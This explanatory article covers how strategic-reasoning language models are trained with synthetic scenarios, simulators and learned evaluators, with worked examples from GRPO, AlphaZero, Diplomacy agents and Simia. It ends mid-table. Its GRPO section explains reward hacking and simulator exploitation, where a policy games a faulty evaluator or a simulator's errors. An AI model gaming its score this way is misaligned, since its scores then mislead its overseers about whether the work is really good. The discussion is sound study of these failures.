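# Training strategic reasoning models on synthetic trajectories, simulated environments and learned evaluators

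## Why strategy lacks training feedback, and how a synthetic pipeline supplies it

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions whose results depend on later events and on how other actors respond. Examples include a company deciding whether to enter a new market, a finance ministry setting a tax, and a government responding to a military threat. AI developers want large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this well. Training a model requires feedback. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make better-scoring answers more likely. Scores for strategic decisions are hard to obtain, so researchers produce them with a synthetic pipeline. They generate situations, simulate what follows from a decision, record the model's choices and have a second model judge the results. The model being trained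 is called the *policy*, which here means a rule that maps a situation to an action, not a government policy.

### Why the feedback is missing

A bicycle maker might expand into a neighbouring country where one large rival holds most of the market, and find three years later that its new subsidiary is losing money. The fault may lie in the decision to enter, the price the firm set in its second year, or a recession that nobody foresaw. The firm cannot separate these causes by trying again, because it will not enter the same market under the same conditions. It also cannot observe how it would have performed had it stayed out.

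Luck makes a single result even weaker evidence. Suppose a sound entry plan succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. An observer who initially thinks either kind of plan equally likely should, after one success, put the chance that the plan was sound at only 60%. Getting past 95% takes eight more successes than failures, which requires an average of 40 launches if the plan is sound.

Organisations face this problem all the time and cope with it imperfectly. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how they learn from rare events and describes a tension between agreeing on an interpretation of the past and getting it right. Individual experts are no better placed. According to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience builds expertise only where it brings immediate and accurate feedback. The task must also be predictable.

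In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that whether to trust a professional's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. People can develop skill even in uncertain environments, and Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare among the settings where good moves reliably improve the odds. Long-range political forecasting is different because the available cues predict almost nothing. A simulator can give a policy the repetition that poker players get and generals mostly do not. But if the real environment has no regularities to learn, the policy will learn ones that exist only in the simulator.

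*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, lists the obstacles to training a model in the real world as cost, danger, privacy problems and the inability to reset the world and run it again. Its example is a self-driving system learning on public roads. A bicycle firm that let an untrained model run its foreign subsidiary would risk only money, but the model would get just one result every few years.

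Mathematics and programming don't have these problems. A rule can compare a final answer with the known one, and a computer can run a program against test cases in seconds. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of feedback to train the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each of 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, which produced about 5.3 million scored answers. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A firm can't enter a market millions of times to get as much feedback on its strategy.

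Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that this kind of training began with code and mathematics, which still supply most of its tasks. One interviewee pointed out that even in code, many programs pass the same tests although some reflect better engineering decisions, which the tests don't measure. In strategy, tests like these would miss almost everything that makes one answer better than another.

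### The decision problem in symbols

The standard way to write down a problem of this kind is the *Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- S, the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment, including what each actor knows and has: the firm's cash, its costs, the rival's price.
- A, the set of actions, such as entering, waiting or cutting the price.
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition function: the probability that state s′ comes next if the firm takes action a in state s.
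- R(s, a), the reward: a number for taking that action in that state, for instance the year's profit.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. The aim is a policy π with the highest expected discounted return:

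J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ can by itself determine whether a firm should enter a market. Suppose entry costs 10 million now and earns 4 million in each of the next four years. The plan is worth about +2.4 million if γ is 0.9, but about −2.9 million if γ is 0.7, in which case the firm should not enter. Whoever builds the training problem has to choose γ, and that choice determines how patient the policy will be.

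Strategy fits this framework poorly in two ways. First, the firm never sees the full state, because it does not know its rival's costs or intentions. Li and colleagues therefore use the *partially observable* version, in which the policy depends on the history of observations and actions. Second, the framework treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed part of P, but a rival that studies the firm and adapts will change P while the policy is still learning it.

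In the bicycle firm's case, then, nobody knows P, the rewards arrive years late, and each starting state occurs only once. A synthetic pipeline replaces P, the rewards and the starting states with artificial versions.

### The four stages

*State generation* produces the starting situations and tasks. A language model can write thousands of variants of the bicycle firm, in which the firm is rich or indebted, its rival is passive or aggressive, and a tariff is or isn't pending. The tasks' difficulty also needs tuning, because a policy learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one thought a task was ready to be discarded once the success rate reached around 70%.

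*Simulation* supplies the consequences of each action by returning the next state. The simulator may be fixed rules, program code, a trained network or a prompted language model. For the bicycle firm, code might compute sales from price with a demand equation, while a language model plays the rival's board and writes its reply to a price cut. The equation is easy to inspect but leaves out most of what happens in a market. A language model can respond to anything, although nobody can inspect it to see why it gave a particular reply. Li and colleagues found that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but research on fidelity, meaning how closely the environment matches the real setting, lags behind. Fidelity is the harder and more important test for strategy, because a policy can also score well by relying on the simulator's errors, a failure known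 as simulator exploitation.

*Trajectory generation* is the stage at which a model acts, either the policy itself or a stronger "teacher" model. Each run through the simulator is called a rollout, and it produces a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of states, reasoning, actions and responses. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025) describes an unusual method for agents that operate software, in which a teacher first explores a simulated digital world without instructions and a later step writes an instruction that fits what the teacher did. For the bicycle firm, a teacher would run the business for five simulated years, and a later step would write a brief from the board to match what it did. This method produces varied trajectories that the simulator can certainly execute, but it doesn't ensure that the teacher's decisions were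 wise.

The last stage is *learned evaluation*. A learned evaluator is a model that scores a trajectory, or the state it ends in, in place of an observed real result. It is useful because many simulators return prose instead of a number, and some aims, such as staying out of a war without conceding anything vital, have no simple numerical measure. Even when a simulator reports a profit, the result of a five-year run is little guide to year ten. The evaluator is often a language model with a rubric, a list of points to mark. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, data companies hire management consultants and other professionals to write these rubrics.

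Evaluators can also supplement a clear outcome. *Stratagem* (2026) trains a policy on tic-tac-toe, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation game, all of which end in a win or a loss, and adds a language model's assessment of the reasoning in the trajectories. To save money, only a fraction of the trajectories get the full assessment, and the rest receive the batch average. The game results can still be used to check the evaluator, whereas a market-entry plan provides no such result.

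### From scores to a changed policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate selected good trajectories by making each recorded word more likely in the context where it appeared. One good trajectory is enough to train on, which is why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered SFT the practical choice when good trajectories are easy to get and a reliable grader is not. However, the training data includes only what the teacher did, so the model doesn't learn what would have gone wrong if the teacher had acted differently.

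In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader scores the behaviour of the model being trained, called the policy, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely and lower-scoring behaviour less likely. The algorithm has to compare each score with a baseline, since 0.7 is good if the policy usually gets 0.5 but not if it usually gets more than 0.7. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a separate network to predict the usual score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses less compute because it samples several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group's average. Strategists can't make this comparison in the real world, because they can't try several plans from the same starting state and see the result of each.

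For attempt i with score rᵢ, GRPO computes an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy produces four plans for the bicycle firm, two of them sound, and the evaluator gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Correct scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the evaluator wrongly passes the third plan, perhaps because it includes a confident revenue forecast, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

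| Plan | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sell through a local distributor (sound) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2. Borrow heavily and build a factory at once (poor) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 3. Undercut the rival and assume it will not react (poor) | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4. Run a trial in one city, then decide (sound) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

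One wrong mark has changed all four numbers. The policy now learns to undercut rivals and expect no reply as strongly as it learns to run a trial first. The two sound plans get less reinforcement than they should, and the factory plan gets a harsher penalty although it hasn't changed. Most of the increase in that penalty comes from the higher mean, which leaves the plan 0.75 below it instead of 0.5. The rest comes from dividing by a smaller standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division gives larger advantages to groups in which nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail.

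*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes exactly how such a group changes the model. With pass-or-fail scores, the update points from the average of the failed attempts towards the average of the passed ones, and is multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. In the mismarked group, the bad plan makes up a third of the direction in which the policy moves. The standard deviation has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.43, so an engineer would not notice the error from the size of the step.

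The same result explains why a lenient evaluator is useless even when it does no harm. If all four plans pass, the standard deviation of their scores is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all four fail. With a success rate p and groups of size G, the probability that all plans pass or all fail is p^G + (1−p)^G. For groups of four, that is one group in eight at a 50% success rate and about two in three at 10%. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% when the model makes eight attempts per problem.

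How much damage a faulty evaluator does depends on the kind of fault. If it flips its verdict at random on a tenth of all plans, sound plans average 0.9 and poor ones 0.1, so the ranking survives and training mostly just slows down. An evaluator that overrates confident forecasts is far worse, because every group pushes the policy towards making more of them. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Training past the point where true quality begins to fall is called over-optimisation. GRPO caps how much a single update can exploit the scores and penalises straying from a reference model, but these measures slow the policy's drift without correcting its direction.

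*DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek kept learned evaluators out of the reasoning part of its training because of this danger. It used them for general requests such as writing, where no rule can check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the second RL stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. Developers of strategic models can hardly do the same, because their training has no rule-checked part.

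Delayed feedback also makes it hard to tell which decisions were good. In its basic form, GRPO gives every word of a trajectory the same advantage, so a clever entry decision and the foolish price war that follows it get the same score. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately and crediting each word with the scores of the steps that followed, which beat a single final score on two mathematics benchmarks. Using this method for the bicycle firm would require an evaluator that can tell in year two whether the price was right, and nobody had the feedback to learn that judgement.

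### What holds the pipeline to the world

Companies already sell simulated practice of this sort. The Atlantic, in a report relayed by WOWO, described fictional companies with financial records, internal emails and office gossip, where AI agents practice professional work. One of them is Cirrus Sleep, a bedding firm invented by the data company Turing. *Introducing CEO Bench*, by Turing's Weichsel (2026), presents it as a test with more than 1,100 files, on which the best of six models averaged 41.3 out of 100.

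A pipeline can run entirely without data from a real market. The generator creates the firm, the simulator produces the rival's behavior, and the evaluator scores the result. If developers repeatedly train new generators on that output, it can lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. A *real-world anchor* limits this loss by constraining the pipeline with real data, rules or results. For the bicycle firm, published tariffs and prices could anchor the starting states. Records of how incumbents treated earlier entrants could anchor the simulator, and the later financial accounts of firms that entered the market could anchor the evaluator.

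These anchors support different parts of a pipeline. Some builders of simulated workplaces now buy the Slack messages and emails of defunct start-ups, and Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* reports that one broker has handled nearly 100 such deals in a year. These archives make the simulated office realistic. Each also records how one failed company's decisions turned out, but not what would have happened if its managers had chosen differently. A pipeline can therefore use a lot of real data and still have no real evidence that one plan is better than another. For each case, we should ask what the real-world anchor is and whether it supports the score.

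## Diplomacy: self-play where the rules are exact

Synthetic pipelines are most reliable in board games, because the simulator can be the real environment. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move and who has won, so a program that applies them correctly has no errors for a policy to exploit. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) relied on this to build DeepMind's AlphaZero. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without any human games.

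AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each move a. It also returns a value v, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before every move, a search explores many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π(a), which is normally better than p(a) because the search has looked ahead. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides this way until the game ends with a result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

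(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term moves the value estimate towards the actual result. If the network gave a position 0.3 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The other term trains the network to guess immediately what the search took time to find.

The value network is a learned evaluator, but the rules determine the result of every game, so if the network overrates some kind of position, results from later games correct it. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. The final version won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues trained it that quickly by using 5,000 of Google's AI chips just to generate games.

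*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans without being given the rules. Its learned model turns the current observation into an internal state and predicts what the search needs, such as the value of a position and the moves worth trying, without having to reproduce the board. MuZero was still superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and it achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games. Its training still used results from the real games, which limited the harm that errors in the learned model could do.

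### Why seven players are different from two

Self-play has a theoretical guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If one player uses an equilibrium strategy, the opponent can't gain by departing from its own, and because the payoffs sum to zero, the first player can't lose by it. For example, someone who plays rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against anybody. A policy that reaches such an equilibrium needs no information about its opponents, so it can train against copies of itself.

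The guarantee does not extend to Diplomacy, a board game about Europe's great powers. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at once. Units have equal strength, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player. In the "no-press" version, players can signal only through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players therefore average one seventh, or about 14.3%.

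Suppose France and Germany can capture a province if one attacks and the other supports that exact attack. If France always attacks and Germany always supports, neither gains by switching alone, but the reverse is just as stable. Self-play settles on one of the two, and the resulting policy will fail with a human ally who expects the other, even though neither player has made a mistake. More computing power doesn't help, because the policy already cooperates perfectly with copies of itself.

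In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested self-play in both settings with DORA, an agent that learned without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions, so on each turn DORA samples some promising ones, estimates the value of the positions they lead to and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. That equilibrium becomes the training target. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck. Its play was superhuman but not a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained only to beat DORA won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

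For the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games.

| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

A difference in strength can't explain these scores, because the stronger agent should have scored above 14.3% as the outsider. Instead, DORA and SearchBot each scored below that among copies of the other. Even two DORAs that differed only in the random seed used for training could not work together.

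Another version of the method started from networks trained on human games and kept taking its candidate actions from the human-trained network. That agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Human data had led it to the conventions that SearchBot shared more than it had made it better at Diplomacy in general.

### piKL: a price for leaving human play

Imitation alone would solve the problem of conventions, but it produces weak players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, cite the chess engine Maia. Its strongest version learned to predict the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it plays below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. Their own method, piKL, takes an imitation model as its *anchor policy* τ and looks for better moves, at a price for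 departing from the anchor. It maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and λ sets the price. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), measures how far the policy π has moved from the anchor, and equals zero if the two are identical. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, which requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

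π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people make a cautious move worth 0 90% of the time and a bold move worth 1 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, so the policy still mostly plays like a person. With λ = 0.25, the bold move's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and the probabilities become 0.14 and 0.86. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.46.

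A very large λ makes the policy match the anchor, and a λ near zero makes it pick the most valuable action. But if the anchor gives an action zero probability, the policy does too at any positive λ, however valuable the action is, so the human data limits what the policy can discover as well as how far it can drift.

In a game with other players, Q(a) depends on what they do. piKL therefore repeats the calculation many times, updating each player's values in response to the others' moves. GRPO similarly penalizes a model for straying from a reference model, but that reference is normally an earlier version of the same model. Anchoring to human play adds information about how partners will behave.

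In no-press Diplomacy with λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, which pulls the agent only mildly towards human play, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the penalty during self-play itself. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, they trained an agent called Diplodocus much as they had trained DORA, but replaced the ordinary equilibrium calculation with an extended form of piKL. The anchor stayed fixed throughout. The penalty also had to stay on, because agents that only started from human-trained networks drifted away from human play during training.

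Diplodocus also allows for differences in how closely people follow human habits. During the calculation, each player draws a value of λ at random, with a high λ keeping the player close to those habits and a low λ letting it mostly pursue value. The agent then chooses its own action with a low λ, so it looks for a strong reply while assuming that the others behave in a fairly human way. Two versions, Low and High, differed in the smaller of the two λ values used in training.

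The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one of four agents. The players knew that one opponent was a program, but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranks below cover the 43 people and agents with at least five games and are based on Elo, a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength.

| Agent | What it trained with | Average score | Rank |
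| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Human-regularised self-play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-regularised self-play, weaker penalty | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | A fixed imitation of human players | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The error margins are one standard error, and they are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans or even BRBot. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

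BRBot learned the best response to a model that imitates human players, which blunders more often than people do. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot overfitted to those weaknesses. In a separate test among AI agents, which had much smaller error margins, BRBot scored 18%, while the two Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%. A policy trained against simulated market rivals could go wrong in the same way, by learning to profit from mistakes that real rivals don't make.

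Later in 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presented Cicero, an agent that also talks to the other players. Its planning module predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, using policies improved through self-play with a penalty for deviating from human behaviour. The module then selects an action for Cicero and a desired action for the player it is talking to. A language model writes a message to match this pair of actions, called the *intent*. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful.

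The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. The messages had no recorded intents, so a separate model labelled each one with the actions it implied. The researchers trained the labeller only on situations where players seemed to be telling the truth, because a lie would have linked the words to the wrong moves. Experts rated messages in 126 game situations. Adding both the board and the intent as inputs raised the share of messages consistent with the position from 62% to 87%, and the share that the experts considered particularly high quality from 21% to 37%.

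Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where the other players did not know it was a program. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Because the opponents were real people, this result tests the whole pipeline, including its assumptions about how people negotiate. But few other strategic problems have exact rules and a clear score. The team also had an archive of 125,261 games between people, while the bicycle firm's managers would probably find at most a few dozen comparable market entries.

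### Does skill at games transfer?

AlphaZero's chess network can do nothing but play chess, and Silver and colleagues trained a separate one for each game. Transfer is more plausible with a language model, since the model that plays the game can also answer other questions. *Stratagem* tests this directly with the three small games described earlier. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and modifies an earlier self-play method called SPIRAL, which learns only from wins and losses. GPT-4 scores the reasoning in two ways, and the advantage of a trajectory becomes

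A = A_game · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where A_game is the advantage from the game result. The transferability score φ runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the reasoning uses general ideas such as expected value, and low if it uses rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen". The other score, ψ, runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game.

In this formula, φ multiplies the game result, so it shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If A_game is −1 for a loss, a player who reasoned abstractly (φ = 1) gets the full penalty, while one who relied on poker clichés (φ = 0) gets none. If the clichés also grew more elaborate from turn to turn (ψ = 1), training makes the losing trajectory more likely, because its advantage is +0.2.

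The results are nonetheless better than SPIRAL's on eight of nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark (% correct) | Before game training | SPIRAL: wins and losses only | With reasoning scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
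| GPQA (science) | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

The most dramatic gains are the least reliable. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so the doubling from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers. The six benchmarks other than AIME and AMC have more questions. On those, ordinary self-play added 7.8 percentage points on average and the learned evaluator's reasoning scores added another 2.6, so most of the improvement came from playing the games.

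Some of the gain may come from practice with the prompt format rather than from better reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base had no prior training in following instructions, and the prompts for both the games and the mathematics tests ask for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box. On an instruction-tuned version of the model, the reasoning scores were still higher than SPIRAL's on all five benchmarks tested, for example 82.2% against 79.4% on MATH500. But that comparison omits the model's scores before game training, so it doesn't show how much the games contributed.

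Nearly all the evidence that the skill transferred comes from mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, where answers are already easy to check. The only strategic tests were three unfamiliar games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten matches of each. The model trained with reasoning scores won more often than SPIRAL's model in all three, but no test involved a decision whose consequences arrive late.

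Well-known games are a poor test of strategic skill because a language model may have read how to play them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. The generator uses a seed number to draw a deck, hand sizes and a sequence of phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to peek at the opponent's cards. Each component has an English description, and the program combines these into a rulebook for the players. It then tests the game with random play and rejects it if, for instance, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, and the researchers chose 50 that differed widely in complexity.

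One of their measures of complexity, *temporal contingency*, is close to the definition of strategic reasoning. It is the extent to which the best action now depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. The researchers estimate it by simulating each available action with different later play and unseen cards, and calculating how much the comparison between actions changes. In a tournament of more than 40,000 matches among twelve language models, the gap between the best and worst model was 1.8 chips per game in the third of games with the lowest temporal contingency and 5.0 in the third with the highest. On 27 games small enough to solve exactly, the five frontier models tested broke even against perfect play.

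The ranking also had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on six games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation, and of 0.90 after the researchers controlled for general ability. This suggests that some strategic skill is common to these games, but it doesn't show that training on one kind improves play in another, because Shadarevian and colleagues compared existing models without training any. As training material, the games would offer unlimited starting states, an exact simulator and an exact score, but less practice in dealing with other people. Every match was a single deal against an unknown opponent, and models that reasoned more about the opponent did not win more, although revealing the opponent's strategy was worth about 0.7 chips per game.

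GENSTRAT can produce only games that its components allow. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) aim to train a small language model to turn a written description of any game into a working program. The reward comes from running the code. Automatic checks confirm, for example, that the program doesn't crash and that a finished game allows no further moves. The program must also reproduce about five sample playthroughs, which a larger language model writes from the same description. If the larger model misreads a rule, the reward will favour programs that contain the same mistake. Training improved the small model's programs, though games with hidden information remained difficult.

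## Simia and DreamGym: agents trained in worlds simulated by language models

Nobody can write a program with complete rules for most strategic situations, so some pipelines use a language model as the simulator. Simia at Microsoft and DreamGym at Meta, both from November 2025, trained policies this way. Their tasks involve rebooking flights, editing spreadsheets and shopping online, with no rival that adapts to the policy. But researchers can test the trained policy in existing software for each task, which shows whether practice in a simulated world helps outside it. Both projects call this software the real environment, although it consists of benchmarks built by researchers, not the systems of a working airline or shop.

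### Simia: 90,000 trajectories from 5,000

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) observe that a language model can give sensible answers in place of a database it has never seen. In their example, a customer-service agent (a language model that acts through software) requests an airline customer's profile. The model simulating the database has only the conversation, the specifications of the available tools and one example trajectory that doesn't include this request. It takes what it can from the customer's reservation and makes up a plausible address, date of birth and credit card. The profile then becomes part of the conversation, so later responses can stay consistent with it.

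Simia-SFT uses this ability to turn a small set of recorded "seed" trajectories into a large training set:

1. A language model filters the seeds, discarding any that leave the task unfinished, contain inconsistent reasoning or have the wrong format.
2. The researchers assemble a prompt from the tool specifications, the rules the agent must follow, the expected format and one seed as an example.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, writes an entire new trajectory in a single call. This includes the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, its requests to the tools and the results that come back. The prompt demands a new scenario that needs similar problem-solving and takes about as many turns. Repeated calls with some randomness produce different trajectories from the same seed.
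4. A program repairs small formatting errors, such as missing brackets, and discards trajectories that use non-existent tools or that it cannot read.

The final check covers only form, so a trajectory passes even if the simulated agent grants a refund that the airline's rules forbid and the simulated booking system confirms it. Li, Inan and colleagues acknowledge that the data can only be as correct as the model that writes it. The same model writes both the agent's actions and the world's reactions, so its predictions of what would happen are not checked against anything outside the model.

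For customer service, the researchers generated 90,000 trajectories from about 1,500 airline and 3,500 retail seeds, or about 18 per seed. For office software, they generated 30,000 trajectories from 76 seeds, or about 395 per seed. Each office seed used a single application, and the new tasks combined several.

The main test was τ²-Bench (tau-squared-Bench), in which an agent looks up and changes records, follows company rules and talks to a customer played by GPT-4.1. The scores below are averages for its airline and retail tasks.

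| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after Simia-SFT | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 5,000 seeds only | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Simia-SFT | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Simia-SFT and simulated RL | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 |
| o4-mini | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 |

The open 32-billion-parameter model overtook GPT-4o. Simia-SFT added 25.5 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's score, and training on the seeds alone would have added 11.9.

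It is harder to tell whether the rest came from the simulated world or from a good teacher model. GPT-5 and o4-mini score well above all the models trained on their output, so imitating their decisions should help even if the simulation is poor. With equal amounts of data, models trained on synthetic trajectories beat those trained on the seed trajectories on τ²-Bench and roughly matched them on office and web tasks. But the customer-service seeds predate GPT-5, so the two datasets compared on τ²-Bench differ in teacher as well as environment.

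Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit comes from the simulation itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 trajectories written by GPT-5 solved 40.2% of retail tasks and 30% of airline tasks, against 28.7% and 20% when the trajectories came from o4-mini. The average gap is about 11 points, although GPT-5 scores only 4.4 points higher than o4-mini when doing the tasks itself. GPT-5 may therefore simulate more useful environments as well as make better decisions. On office tasks, however, the two models' trajectories were about equally useful for training.

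Using the same method for strategy would mean relying on a teacher whose strategic judgment is hard to check. GPT-5's score on τ²-Bench is good evidence that its customer-service decisions are worth imitating, but the bicycle firm has no comparable score for market-entry plans.

### One model as the world and the judge

Simia-RL continues training the fine-tuned model as an agent that acts one turn at a time. After each action, o4-mini receives the tool specifications, the history and a reference trajectory, and writes the tool's output, the customer's reply or an error message. At the end, o4-mini grades the whole transcript 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its instructions for office tasks warn against accepting the agent's own claim to have finished. Those for customer service require a 0 if the agent broke the rules to satisfy the customer. GRPO then compares 16 attempts at each task.

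This raised Qwen3-8B's average on τ²-Bench by only 1.7 points, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.7 points. Because o4-mini is both the simulator and the judge, it can miss its own simulation mistakes when judging.

The gains were larger on OfficeBench, a test of work across applications such as Word, Excel and email, where the researchers could also run RL in the real environment:

| Qwen2.5-7B on OfficeBench (% solved) | Two applications | Three applications |
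| --- | --- | --- |
| After Simia-SFT | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Then RL in the real environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Then RL in the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, suggests that a simulation can be better practice than the real environment because its signals are more consistent. A case study by Li, Inan and colleagues points to a different explanation. The real software returned the same short failure message every time, whereas the simulator also gave reasons, for instance that a proposed meeting overlapped with the lunch break. A reason like that is useful later because the lunch break is a fact about the task. A simulated rival that explained why a price cut had failed would also speed up training, but its reasons would be o4-mini's guesses about how rivals behave.

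The paper's abstract describes simulation without access to the actual test data, but the simulator's prompt for OfficeBench includes a field for the "Testbed Data of the task". The simulator therefore had real information to work from in the one direct comparison where simulated RL beat real RL.

Other researchers have since found that the benefits are narrow. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, compared Simia's 8-billion-parameter model with the untrained Qwen3-8B on a wider range of tests:

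| Test (score in %) | Qwen3-8B | Simia's 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 28.0 | 51.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 20.8 | 15.1 |
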